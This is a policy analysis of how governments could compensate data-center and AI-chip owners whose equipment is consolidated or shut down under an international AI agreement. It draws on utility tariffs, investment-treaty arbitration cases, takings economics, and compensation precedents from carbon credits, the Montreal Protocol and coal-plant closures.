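How much debt other customers inherit when a data center closes depends on who paid for the equipment at the start. According to WFAE's *Duke Energy comes to an agreement on long-sought large load tariff* (2026), a settlement Duke reached with data-center companies in 2026 made them pay upfront for their own substations but at first spread the cost of other transmission upgrades across all customers. State regulators later wrote their own terms, which also require upfront payment for upgraded transmission lines. In California, the utility PG&E makes large customers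 pay in advance and plans to refund them only if they use as much power as expected. A campus that closed early there could lose its refund.

Power plants are harder to cover because they last much longer than the contracts. Duke's new gas turbines cost $3.2 billion and have a useful life of 35 years, while North Carolina's data-center contracts can be as short as 10 to 15 years. After 15 years of even depreciation, about $1.8 billion would remain. The state's new "stranded generation charge" requires a data center to post collateral for its share of the remaining 20 years. Donald van der Vaart, a commissioner who dissented, objected that this still relies on companies being able to pay when they leave. He doubted that many of them would exist in their present form in 15 years.

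Regulators can also refuse to approve the plant. In September 2026, North Carolina regulators rejected a Duke Energy gas turbine because of its cost and uncertain need (DiGangi, *North Carolina regulators deny Duke Energy gas turbine request over 'staggering' cost*, 2026). But West Virginia approved a $2.5 billion gas plant in November over objections from consumer advocates that it shifted risk to customers (Utility Dive, *West Virginia greenlights $2.5B gas plant*, 2026).

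### Local taxes and jobs

Counties may lose more than electricity customers, because some counties tax a data center's equipment as well as its land and building. If a county taxed the model campus's $4.2 billion book value at 1 percent, it would collect $42 million a year. With the chips gone and the site worth $0.9 billion, it would collect $9 million. The $33 million annual loss would shrink over time, because the chips would have lost their taxable value within three years anyway unless the owner replaced them. A county that had granted generous tax breaks would lose much less.

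Such sites usually employ few permanent workers relative to their cost. If 100 people worked at the model campus for an average of $100,000 a year, a closure would cost them $10 million in annual wages. A half-built campus could employ far more people, but only until construction ended. Places that received relocated chips might gain some of the revenue and jobs, which would reduce the national loss but not help the county that lost them.

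### What a scheme might cover

Takings law would probably leave most of these losses uncompensated, so any payment would have to come from the statute that sets up the scheme.

| Item | Cost at the model campus | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the site's value | About $0.9 billion | Pay the owner a fixed share of the estimated fall |
| Minimum grid charges | $15.3 million a year | Pay the utility until another customer takes the capacity |
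| Loss on reselling contracted power | $18 million a year | Pay part of the gap between contract and market price |
| Property tax | $33 million in the first year | Pay the county a sum that shrinks each year |
| Wages | $10 million a year | Severance pay or retraining |

The building is the most expensive item and the easiest to overpay for. If the government promised to cover the whole gap between book value and sale price, the owner would have little reason to look for a good buyer. A fixed payment would let the owner keep any gain from a better sale, but it would be too generous for a site with a valuable grid connection and too low for a remote one. The scheme could vary the payment according to how much transferable power each site has.

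Grid charges are far smaller, and paying them would protect households that had no part in the decision to build. The payment should go straight to the utility, since a bankrupt owner's lenders might otherwise claim it. It should stop once a new customer takes the capacity, or the utility would collect twice for the same line.

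## Handling claims by foreign owners

A foreign company can sometimes win money from a government when a local company in the same position would get nothing. Many pairs of countries have signed investment treaties promising to treat each other's investors fairly and to compensate them for expropriation. Most of these treaties let an investor take the host government directly to arbitration. The tribunal applies the treaty and international law rather than the host country's rules on compensation. It can order the government to pay, and courts in most countries will enforce the award. Unlike political risk insurance, this protection costs the owner nothing in advance.

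### The steps of a claim

Suppose the model campus is abroad and its foreign owner holds all the shares in the local company that runs it. The owner must first show that the treaty covers both the investor and the investment. It should have little difficulty, because treaties usually define an investment broadly enough to include shares, equipment, loans and some contracts. A foreign lender might also qualify, and would then be in a better position than Omnia, which lost its steel contract without compensation. A developer that only bought computing services from abroad probably would not qualify, because tribunals tend to look for a lasting commitment of money in the host country.

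The owner can then claim expropriation, which is direct if the government takes the property and indirect if the owner keeps title but the government's measures amount to a "substantial deprivation". Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold*, a legal blog post, explains that replacing a company's managers or running its daily operations can meet this test, even if production continues. An order to hand chips to a state-run facility might therefore count as indirect expropriation even if the owner still earned income from them.

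When the owner keeps control, the result may depend on what the tribunal compares the loss with. A two-year shutdown cuts the model campus's value by 61 percent and, because of the loan, makes the owner's shares worthless. But if the local company owned three identical campuses and inspectors idled one, the company would lose only 20 percent of the value of its assets.

An owner can also claim a breach of fair and equitable treatment. This standard covers arbitrary or discriminatory decisions and, under many treaties, the breach of expectations on which the investor reasonably relied. The owner does not have to show a near-total loss, so this claim is more useful to an owner whose chips stay in place under new limits. A written promise from the host government that the campus could train large models would be strong evidence for the claim.

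Delays by officials are harder to challenge. In *Chemtura v. Canada* (2010), a US pesticide maker complained that Canada had taken 28 months to register a replacement product when 15 should have been enough. The tribunal blamed both sides for the delay and found no breach. An extra 13-month wait for permission to move a chip would use up more than a fifth of a five-year life, but the owner would probably still have to prove unfairness or bad faith.

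Many treaties also protect an investor's right to transfer capital out of the country. Wolters Kluwer cites *Karkey v. Pakistan* (2017), in which the tribunal applied such a clause to ships that Pakistan had detained. An owner could make the same argument against a ban on exporting chips, though treaty wording varies.

### Full compensation

The general rule on damages comes from a dispute between Germany and Poland over a nitrate factory at Chorzów. In 1928 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that reparation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". Tribunals still use this standard when a state has broken a treaty.

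For a lawful expropriation, investment treaties usually set compensation at fair market value immediately before the government acted or before its plan became public, whichever came first. The date matters greatly to an owner with debts. If news of treaty talks cut the value of the model campus from $4.1 billion to $3.0 billion, the shares would fall from $2.3 billion to $1.2 billion, so valuing them after the news would cut the award almost in half.

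A later valuation date can favor the owner if prices rise. In *ADC v. Hungary* (2006), Hungary had taken over the operation of two airport terminals from foreign investors. The tribunal rejected Hungary's defense that it was bringing its law into line with European rules. Because the expropriation was unlawful and the terminals had become more valuable, the tribunal used their value at the time of the award and ordered Hungary to pay $76.2 million. Chip owners might ask for the same treatment if a limit on production made old chips scarce.

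Interest can add a great deal to an award. Chemtura waited almost eight years from its first notice of arbitration to the award. Over that period, 5 percent compound interest would raise a $2.3 billion award to about $3.4 billion.

### Safety as a defense

A government's main defense would be that consolidation is a good-faith safety rule within its police powers. The *Chemtura* case supports this defense. Canada ended Chemtura's licenses for products containing lindane, a pesticide, after a review found health risks. According to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*, the company claimed $78.6 million under the North American Free Trade Agreement. It lost and had to pay all the arbitration costs and half of Canada's legal fees. The tribunal found lindane products were only a small part of the Canadian subsidiary's business, so Canada had not substantially deprived Chemtura of its investment. It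 also found the ban was a valid use of police powers because it protected health and did not discriminate.

The tobacco company Philip Morris did no better against Uruguay, which had limited each cigarette brand to one variety and required health warnings to cover 80 percent of the pack. The company withdrew seven of its 13 varieties and filed a claim through Swiss subsidiaries under the treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2018), a case summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, reports that the tribunal dismissed every claim in 2016 and ordered the company to pay $7 million toward Uruguay's legal expenses. The tribunal also held that tobacco investors could only have expected regulation to become stricter.

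Both decisions help a government less than they first appear to, because in each case the investor still had a working business and the tribunal could have rejected the expropriation claim on that ground alone. Neither tribunal had to decide whether police powers excuse a rule that leaves the investor with nothing, which is the question a long shutdown of the model campus would raise.

Scientific evidence may matter just as much. Uruguay did not have to prove that its measures reduced smoking, partly because the World Health Organization's tobacco convention already supported them. IISD doubts that tribunals would defer as much where there is less scientific agreement and no such convention. An AI treaty could fill the convention's role, but owners could still call experts who dispute the danger. Gary Born, one of the three arbitrators in the Uruguay case, thought even the limit on varieties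 was arbitrary.

States have lost when a tribunal doubted the reason for a measure or found that a good reason did not excuse payment. In *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003), the tribunal awarded $5.5 million after concluding that Mexico had refused to renew a hazardous-waste landfill's permit because of local opposition rather than a serious threat to health. In *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000), Costa Rica owed $16 million for land it had taken for a nature reserve, because an environmental purpose did not change the duty to pay for expropriated property.

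Some governments settle claims by foreign owners. Newfoundland seized the paper company AbitibiBowater's assets in the province after the company announced that it would close a mill. TheCourt.ca's *Chemtura v. Canada* (2010) reports that Canada agreed to pay the company $130 million, and attributes the settlement to the weakness of Canada's case. A government that took chips from one foreign owner, without a general rule, would have a similarly weak case.

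A state can also plead necessity, but the plea succeeds only if the state faces a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest and has no other way to avert it. Owners might reply that inspectors could have monitored the chips where they were, or that experts disagree about whether the danger is imminent.

### The Nexperia dispute

The Dutch government already faces such a claim over the chipmaker Nexperia. The company is based in Nijmegen and makes simple chips that carmakers need, and the Chinese technology group Wingtech has owned it since 2019. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used an emergency law from 1952 to give himself the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, because he feared it would move technology and production to China. In October the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, imposed its own measures and removed Wingtech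 from control.

The minister suspended his order in November 2025, but the court's measures remained in place. In May 2026 Wingtech said it would begin arbitration under the treaty between China and the Netherlands and seek more than $8 billion, according to the NL Times article *Chinese owner of Nexperia demands $8 billion from Netherlands over government takeover*.

Wolters Kluwer's analysis, written before Wingtech put a figure on its losses, considers an expropriation claim doubtful because the minister had not yet blocked any decision. It finds a breach of fair treatment more plausible but still hard to prove. The treaty has no national-security exception, so the Netherlands might have to plead necessity.

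Wingtech must also show that the minister caused its losses. A lawyer quoted in Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* points out that the Dutch state could blame the court's measures instead. Wingtech could answer that courts are part of the state, although tribunals are reluctant to overrule national judges. Wingtech reported a net loss of more than €1 billion for 2025, but this includes a large accounting loss from no longer being able to count Nexperia's foreign subsidiaries in its results. A tribunal would want evidence of how much value the shares had lost.

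Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages* reports that the treaty claim was still open in November 2026. By then the dispute was also in the courts of both countries. Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) describes a separate suit that Wingtech brought in China against Nexperia and three of its executives. Infobae's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026) puts that claim at 8 billion yuan, or about $1.2 billion, and reports that a Chinese court has barred Nexperia entities and executives from selling shares, assets or intellectual property.

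On 11 November the Dutch Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the order had no effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The officials the court put in charge of Nexperia are asking investors about buying a stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech calls the officials' plan to split Nexperia an expropriation.

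An AI agreement could produce the same deadlock if a company's chips were in one country and its parent company in another. One court might order a manager to switch the chips off while another ordered the manager to keep them running.

### Which foreign owners have a treaty

Many of the largest foreign AI investments have no treaty protection, because the United States has few investment treaties with the countries where its technology companies build most.

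| Owner and location | Treaty that lets the owner sue | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| US companies in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar | None | Owners depend on contracts and local law |
| US companies in Bahrain and Oman | Investment treaty signed in 1999 (Bahrain); trade agreement signed in 2006 (Oman) | Does not cover sites elsewhere in the Gulf |
| US companies in Malaysia | None | The United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2017 |
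| US companies in India | None | India has also ended most of its older treaties with other countries |
| US companies in Britain, Ireland, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries | None | Some old friendship treaties allow claims only between governments |
| US companies in Poland, Romania and several other eastern EU members | Investment treaties, mostly from the 1990s | Does not cover sites in western Europe |
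| Chinese companies in Malaysia | 1988 investment treaty; 2009 agreement between China and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN | The 1988 treaty mainly covers disputes over the amount of compensation |
| Chinese companies in Indonesia and Thailand | 2009 ASEAN–China agreement | Fair treatment means little more than access to justice |

Google's planned AI hub in Visakhapatnam, India, announced in 2025 at about $15 billion, would therefore have no direct protection under a US treaty. The same applies to the chips or contracts that OpenAI and Oracle hold at Stargate UAE, a campus the Emirati company G42 is building in Abu Dhabi. The companies may still have rights under contracts with the host government, and some such contracts provide for arbitration or promise compensation for changes in the law.

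Chinese companies are better protected in Southeast Asia, since the 2009 agreement lets them claim for expropriation. However, the agreement has exceptions for health and security measures. Many Chinese companies also rent computing capacity in Malaysia rather than own it, and to bring a claim they would have to show that their rental contracts were investments.

Treaty coverage will change as governments revise their investment treaties. HFW's *Asia's Investment Treaty Landscape* (2025), a law-firm briefing, notes that some Asia-Pacific countries are ending or renegotiating theirs. Ending a treaty rarely removes protection at once, because most treaties contain a clause that protects existing investments for another 10 to 20 years.

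### Routing ownership through a third country

A company whose home country lacks a suitable treaty can sometimes gain the protection of one by holding its investment through a subsidiary in another country. Britain's investment treaties with Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates generally treat a company incorporated in Britain as British, so a US hyperscaler that owned its Malaysian data center through a British subsidiary might be able to claim. For India, it might use a Singaporean subsidiary, because a 2005 agreement between India and Singapore allows claims by investors.

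Investment treaties do not protect every foreign owner. Many let the host country deny protection to a shell company with no real business in its home country. Some of Malaysia's treaties cover only projects that the government has approved, and in *Gruslin v. Malaysia* (2000) a Belgian investor lost because the investment lacked this approval.

The company must also restructure before the dispute becomes foreseeable. Philip Morris rearranged the ownership of its Australian business to gain treaty protection when a dispute over cigarette packaging was already foreseeable. According to IISD, the tribunal called this an abuse of rights in 2015 and refused to hear the claim. A think tank's draft treaty would probably not make a dispute over chips foreseeable, but an announcement that governments had begun negotiations might.

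### What an AI agreement could say about claims

Governments could limit these claims in the AI agreement. The simplest way is a carve-out, a clause that excludes consolidation measures from investment arbitration. The Trans-Pacific Partnership has a carve-out that lets members block claims over tobacco control.

A clause for AI chips would need to state that members owe investors no compensation under their investment treaties for measures the agreement requires. In *Eco Oro v. Colombia* (2021), a Canadian company challenged limits on mining in a protected mountain ecosystem. The Canada–Colombia trade agreement said that nothing in it prevented environmental measures of this kind, but the tribunal decided that Colombia could adopt the measures and still have to compensate investors for them. The tribunal found unfair treatment but no expropriation. In 2024 it awarded no damages because the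 company had not proved its loss.

Such a clause would bind only the members. If the United States and Malaysia joined but Britain did not, the British subsidiary could still use the treaty between Britain and Malaysia. Members could ask non-member countries to accept the same clause, or agree not to pay more to owners who claim through non-members, though that agreement would not bind a tribunal.

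Countries that have signed a treaty can issue a joint interpretation, a statement of what its terms mean, more quickly than they can amend it. Canada, Mexico and the United States issued one in 2001 to narrow NAFTA's promise of fair treatment. Signatories to other treaties could state that a non-discriminatory consolidation order is not an indirect expropriation. NAFTA made such interpretations binding on tribunals, but many treaties do not, and a tribunal might refuse to apply one that in effect amended the treaty or was issued after a claim had begun.

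These clauses save governments money by leaving owners with less protection. A government that wanted to pay some compensation but cap the total could negotiate a lump sum. In 1979 China agreed to pay $80.5 million for American property it had seized after the 1949 revolution. A US commission had valued the losses at about $197 million, so owners received roughly 41 cents on the dollar before interest. At that rate, the owner of the model campus would get about $0.94 billion for shares worth $2.3 billion. A lump sum is quick to agree on, but owners have little say in it.

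A claims commission can hear foreign owners' claims. The best-known example is the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two governments created in 1981 to settle disputes arising from the Iranian revolution. Each government appointed three of the tribunal's nine members, and those six chose the other three. Americans had to file their claims within a year and could not bring the same claims in US courts. Those with claims of at least $250,000 could argue their own cases.

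The Iran-US Claims Tribunal's awards to Americans were paid reliably because $1 billion of Iran's frozen assets went into an account for them, and Iran had to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. The tribunal awarded Americans more than $2 billion. Deciding every small claim separately proved too slow, so in 1990 the two governments settled the remaining ones for $105 million, and a US commission divided the money among the claimants.

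A commission for AI chips could likewise settle small claims from a price list, hold individual hearings only for large ones, and use the same valuation date for all claims. Member states would have to deposit money at the start because there would be no frozen assets to pay claims from. The agreement should require owners to give up their treaty claims when they accept payment, and let the commission deduct anything they had already received from a national scheme.

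Barring owners from bringing claims elsewhere also creates legal risk. When the US Supreme Court upheld the transfer of claims to the Iran tribunal in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), it left open whether owners could seek compensation from the US government for losing their right to sue. An American company could raise that question again if the US government traded away its strong claim against another country.

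## Setting a cut-off date for compensation

A company that expects the government to pay for its chips has less reason to stop buying them when a treaty looks likely. A cut-off date limits this effect by denying compensation for chips bought after it. Chips that qualify are priced as of the valuation date.

The cut-off date could change the compensation bill as much as the price set for the equipment. At the rate of spending given earlier, an 18-month gap between the first treaty talks and the consolidation order would roughly double the cost of the equipment that a scheme without a cut-off had to cover.

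### Compensation as free insurance

Suppose a chip costs 100 and will earn 130, unless a consolidation regime makes it worthless first. If the probability of that is *q*, then without compensation a buyer can expect to earn 130 × (1 − *q*), which exceeds 100 only if *q* is below about 23 percent. If the government repays the full cost, the buyer either makes a profit of 30 or breaks even, so the expected profit is positive whenever *q* is below 100 percent.

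At *q* = 40 percent, the chip earns 78 on average, so the purchase wastes 22. A buyer with full compensation still expects a profit of 18, because taxpayers can expect to pay 40. Even partial compensation can have this effect. The smallest repayment that makes buying worthwhile, as a share of the chip's cost, is:

**Share = 1.3 − 0.3 ÷ *q***

| Probability of the regime | Expected profit without compensation | Expected profit with cost repaid in full | Smallest share of cost that makes buying worthwhile |
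|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 27 | None needed |
| 40% | −22 | 18 | 55% |
| 60% | −48 | 12 | 80% |
| 80% | −74 | 6 | 93% |

The example overstates the risk for a chip that can earn money before the regime starts. If the 130 came in evenly over five years and the regime could start only after two, the owner would already have earned 52, and buying without compensation would be profitable on average as long as the probability of the regime was below about 38 percent. Buildings and power equipment take longer to recover their cost, so a promise of compensation should affect investment in them more.

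*The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) found that if an owner's choices do not affect whether the government takes the land, paying no compensation is efficient and paying full compensation is not. Owners who expect full compensation invest too much in property that the government may soon take. People take more risks when someone else bears the loss, which economists call moral hazard.

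Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, extended the argument to all legal changes. In his view, uncertainty about government action is much like other uncertainty, which society normally leaves to the market. A chip buyer, for instance, already runs the risk that a better chip will appear next year, and the government does not insure against that. In a later model, Kaplow found that exemptions for existing property and gradual phase-ins are inefficient for the same reason as cash compensation, because they shield people from some of the effects of their actions.

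*Legal Transitions* (Adler) summarizes Kaplow's case against compensation as applying where the new rule is itself desirable. People who think consolidation would be a mistake could therefore accept Kaplow's reasoning and still reject his conclusion. Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputes the overinvestment result itself. In his analysis, landowners invest efficiently whatever the compensation rule, and they also authorize an efficient amount of taking. That result may not apply to chips, because a few companies own most of them and have much less say over a treaty than Miceli's landowners have over takings.

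### Arguments for paying owners

In 1988, Perry Shapiro, who had co-written the 1984 article, and William Fischel pointed out that a government that doesn't have to pay compensation may act carelessly. If officials can switch off $100 billion of chips at no cost to their budget, they may do so for a very small gain in safety. Having to pay would make them compare the gain with the cost.

Kaplow's argument also assumes that owners can insure themselves. Masur and Nash, in the *NYU Law Review*, conclude that private markets cannot provide adequate insurance against legal change because insurers cannot price the risk, so the task falls to government. Chip owners already face this problem, since political risk insurance does not normally cover acts of the owner's own government. A hyperscaler's shareholders can spread their risk by owning other shares, but a neocloud with one large customer and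 a chip-backed loan has no comparable protection.

Frank Michelman's 1967 article on fairness and takings gives another reason to pay. He argued that, on efficiency grounds, the government should pay when the cost of settling claims is lower than what he called demoralization costs. These include the distress of people who lose property without payment, and the investment that they and others give up because they fear the same treatment.

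Michelman's test can justify treating buyers differently according to when they bought. An owner who installed chips in 2024, with no treaty under discussion, could reasonably feel singled out if denied compensation. One who bought a week after governments signed an agreement took a known risk, and refusing to compensate them would discourage few other investors. A scheme can reflect this difference by covering only chips bought before a cut-off date.

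### When extra chips add to the danger

The example so far assumes that an extra chip harms nobody except an unlucky buyer. But if consolidation is justified, each extra chip may also increase the danger or make the agreement harder to enforce. Suppose this harm is worth 20 per chip and the probability of the regime is 10 percent. Without compensation, the buyer expects a profit of 17, but society as a whole loses 3. With full compensation, the buyer's expected profit rises to 27, while taxpayers pay 10 on average and everyone exposed to the danger still bears the harm of 20.

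In this case, refusing compensation would not be enough to prevent the purchase. The government would need a tax on new chips or a limit on their number, such as the production limit in the MIRI draft.

Extra chips could also make the regime less likely. If governments had promised full compensation, a larger stock would increase the bill and might deter them from agreeing to the regime. Without any promise of compensation, it would give more companies and lenders a reason to oppose the regime. Blume and colleagues found that neither full nor zero compensation is generally efficient when owners' investments can affect the government's decision. An early cut-off would limit the bill but not the opposition from companies and lenders.

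### Factories that made more waste gas

Paying people to get rid of something can lead them to produce more of it. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as waste. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a carbon market under the Kyoto Protocol, gave factories in developing countries credits for destroying HFC-23, and the factories could sell those credits to polluters in rich countries. Each ton destroyed earned 11,700 credits, which were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas.

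Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not earn credits than in periods when they could. The CDM's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 the factories made.

The CDM had a form of cut-off. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) explains that most versions of its rules excluded factories that had operated for less than three years between 2001 and 2004. This kept out new factories, but existing ones could still increase their claims because their credit limits depended on output up to 2004, and regulators had announced the program in 2003. Managers therefore had a year or more to raise production and secure a higher limit, and an earlier study by Michael Wara found evidence that they did.

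A chip scheme could repeat this mistake if it covered every data center that opened before the cut-off, because owners could then fill spare halls with new chips and claim compensation for them too. To prevent this, the cut-off would have to apply to each chip individually.

The damage to the climate is disputed. Munnings and colleagues studied 12 projects in China and Mexico and concluded that the excess credits were probably almost equal to real reductions that earned no credits. Their estimate depends on projections of what the factories would have emitted without the CDM. Even if correct, it concerns total emissions and does not show that managers ignored the payments.

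Russian factories that earned credits under a separate Kyoto program provide stronger evidence. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, studied factories that destroyed the greenhouse gases HFC-23 and SF6. Davis (2015), in *Joint Implementation has undermined global climate ambition, study finds*, reports that in 2011 the operators of three plants removed safeguards from their crediting methods and raised waste-gas production to unprecedented levels.

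Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports Schneider's estimate that the Russian plants received 28 million to 33 million extra credits. At one of the plants, waste SF6 rose from 2 percent of useful SF6 output to 16.9 percent after crediting began. The extra waste did not come from making more useful products.

Chip owners would have a similar incentive if compensation exceeded the purchase price. Suppose a price list set compensation for a near-new chip at $22,800, and news of the treaty cut the price of new ones to $18,000. Without a cut-off date, a dealer could buy chips just to surrender them and make $4,800 on each. *The Curious Case of HFC-23*, by the environmental group NRDC, recommends paying factories only enough to cover their extra costs. The equivalent for chips would be to cap compensation at what the claimant spent,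 which would remove the dealer's profit but still insure ordinary buyers against loss.

### Landowners who cut trees early

Refusing to pay is also risky, because owners may act before the rule applies to them. Under the US Endangered Species Act, landowners may not damage habitat where a protected species lives, even if this stops them from selling timber. They usually receive no compensation, but they are allowed to cut the trees if the species has not yet arrived.

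*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) tests for early timber cutting on 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. The endangered red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines there, and protecting one colony could cost a landowner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber sales. The predicted probability of harvest for a 50-year-old stand was 44.1 percent with no woodpeckers within 15 miles and 50.9 percent with many colonies within that distance.

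Lueck and Michael estimated that owners cut between 5,090 and 15,144 acres of mature pine to avoid the law, enough for 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions. They could not tell whether the law had destroyed more habitat than it saved. The effect may also depend on how strict the rules are. In the 1990s the government reduced the acreage landowners had to protect, and Lueck and Michael (2004) found little early cutting in data from that decade.

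Some owners respond much faster. Lueck and Michael cite a newspaper report that landowners rushed to drain wetlands after North Carolina proposed stricter rules in 1999. Within a few months, the landowners had developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland as in a normal year.

Chip owners who expected restrictions without payment could weaken the agreement by rushing through large training runs, shipping hardware to countries outside it, or splitting clusters into groups below the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. A promise to pay for existing chips would reduce the incentive to move or hide them, but it would do little to discourage a last training run, since the owner could complete the run and still claim compensation for the chips.

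### Cut-off dates under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a fund that helps factories in developing countries stop using banned chemicals. At a meeting in September 2007, governments agreed to phase out HCFCs, a group of refrigerants and foam-making chemicals, faster than planned. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2010) records that the fund's committee decided in April 2010 not to pay to convert any HCFC-based manufacturing capacity installed after 21 September 2007, the day the meeting ended.

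Because the committee chose a date in the past, nobody could rush to install equipment before it, but companies had to wait two and a half years to learn which equipment qualified. The fund also had an older rule on factories built after 1995, and in 2007 governments asked it to change that rule. If a scheme relaxes its cut-off once, later buyers may keep buying because they expect it to do so again.

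Governments later gave much more notice for HFCs, the refrigerants that replaced HCFCs. For the first group of developing countries required to act, UNEP gives a cut-off date of 1 January 2020, based on a decision governments made in October 2016. Manufacturers in these countries had more than three years to install equipment that would still qualify for compensation.

China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) describes some Chinese producers speeding up construction of HFC plants to compete for future production quotas, which would depend on output in 2020 to 2022. In 2020 Chinese plants produced 811,000 tonnes of HFCs, less than half of their 1.683 million tonnes of capacity, according to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies. The quotas may explain part of this excess capacity, but companies can also overbuild for ordinary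 commercial reasons.

China's government later gave only four days' notice of a freeze on new capacity for five common HFCs. It issued the circular on 28 December 2021, and the freeze took effect on 1 January, according to Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants*. A company can't build a chemical plant in four days, but it might be able to buy chips that a dealer has in stock.

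### Choosing a date for chips

To avoid a rush, governments could make the cut-off effective the day they announce it, preferably when they first say that they are negotiating. If the regime is unlikely, an early cut-off should do little harm. In the example, companies keep buying chips without compensation as long as they put the probability of the regime below 23 percent. But lenders may be more cautious, so a neocloud that thinks the regime unlikely could still struggle to finance new chips.

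The scheme must also define what counts as a purchase. The Montreal fund used the installation date, but a chip buyer may pay a large deposit months before delivery. Suppose a company had ordered $4.0 billion of chips and paid a deposit of $0.8 billion that it could not recover. Under an installation-date rule, it would receive nothing. But accepting every signed order would encourage companies to sign large contracts just before the announcement. The scheme could instead refund only the deposit, if the company had paid it before the cut-off.

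Chips installed by the cut-off date should probably remain eligible for compensation when they change hands. Otherwise a struggling owner could sell only at a steep discount, and a lender that repossessed chips after the cut-off might lose its claim.

A US cut-off would be more secure in a law than in a press statement. Congress can decide which owners receive payments that the Constitution does not require, such as money for lost training income. If the government seized chips bought after the cut-off, their owners could still bring a takings claim, but *McCutchen* suggests that a specific earlier law would weaken it.

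### Declining payments, early notice and registration

A scheme could reduce the payment gradually to avoid an all-or-nothing deadline, but companies would then go on making wasteful purchases for several months. Suppose it repays the full cost of chips bought before an announcement and 5 percentage points less for each month after that. If buyers put the probability of the regime at 40 percent, purchases stop making sense after nine months, when the payment falls to 55 percent. If they put it at 60 percent, purchases stop making sense after four months.

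Payments can also shrink the later an owner complies. After the CDM credits lost their main buyers, China paid its own factories to destroy HFC-23. IGSD (2024), an environmental policy institute, reports that the subsidy fell from 4 yuan per ton of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2014 to 1 yuan in 2019 and then ended. If the payment for chips fell by 2 percent a month, the owner of the model campus would lose about $46 million for each month it delayed surrendering $2.3 billion of chips. The scheme would have to excuse delays that were the government's fault, such as a shortage of space at the receiving site.

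Early notice can replace some compensation. Two years' notice would let the owner of the model campus collect two of its three remaining contract payments and reduce its loan from $1.8 billion to $0.6 billion. But it would also allow two more years of unrestricted training, which is hard to reconcile with a treaty meant to stop dangerous AI. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, analyzes delayed implementation in the same framework as compensation, since both change what investors do and how much risk they bear. Notice would work best with an immediate cut-off, so that owners could use the time to earn back old investments but could not claim compensation for new ones.

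Making registration a condition of payment would help enforce either approach. The Montreal fund did this for an HCFC that some countries imported in ready-mixed foam ingredients and had not counted in their official consumption figures. To get help, these countries had to list the companies that used the mixtures and how much they used, and the fund would not pay for quantities they left out. A chip scheme could require owners to submit serial numbers, locations and purchase records by a fixed date. Inspectors would then have a list to check, and owners could not later pass off new chips as old ones.

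Owners may hesitate to register if they fear that the government will use the list to restrict them without paying. The woodpecker program addressed a similar fear through Safe Harbor agreements, introduced in 1995. A landowner agreed to protect a base population of the birds, and the government promised no further restrictions on the land. For a chip registry, the government could promise owners minimum compensation in writing, and the promise would bind it even if the final scheme were less generous.

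Owners who bought after the cut-off would have the least reason to register. China faced a similar problem with HCFC-22 factories built after April 2015, which had to dispose of their HFC-23 without a subsidy. Inside Climate News (2021) reported that ten companies had built or were building such capacity. According to UN documents, the subsidy program eliminated 98 percent of HFC-23 emissions from the 11 producers it covered. But almost 16,000 tons a year were still entering the atmosphere worldwide, and experts thought a considerable share probably came from China. No one had shown that the unsubsidized factories were responsible, and three of the subsidized producers had also expanded or planned to.

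A small payment might persuade owners to declare chips bought after the cut-off. If the government repaid 10 percent of the cost, buying chips in the example would be profitable up to a 25 percent probability of consolidation, compared with 23 percent without the payment. The payment would therefore encourage few extra purchases, but it might be too small to persuade an owner who could earn much more by keeping the chips hidden.

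## Learning from paid closures of power plants

Several governments have made private companies close working power plants early and had to decide what to pay them. Germany negotiated with some owners, held auctions for others and spent years in court with the rest. The Canadian province of Alberta makes yearly payments to its coal companies, while the Netherlands gave owners long notice instead of paying them.

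### Negotiated payments for German lignite

In 2020 Germany passed a law to end coal power by 2038. Part of that power comes from lignite, a soft brown coal that holds too little energy to be worth moving far, so power stations burn it beside the mine. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024), Germany negotiated with the lignite companies instead of holding an auction for two reasons. Closing a lignite plant also disrupts its mine, and two companies, RWE and LEAG, controlled 90 percent of lignite capacity, which left little room for competition.

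Under the law, RWE was to receive €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion. RWE's installations total about 8,800 megawatts, so its payment is roughly €295,000 per megawatt.

EU members need the Commission's approval for state aid, which is public money that gives a company an advantage over its competitors. The Commission opened an inquiry in March 2021 because it doubted Germany's forecast of lost profits. The forecast assumed that plants would otherwise have run for another 48 to 70 years, even though 13 of RWE's 16 installations dated from the 1960s and 1970s.

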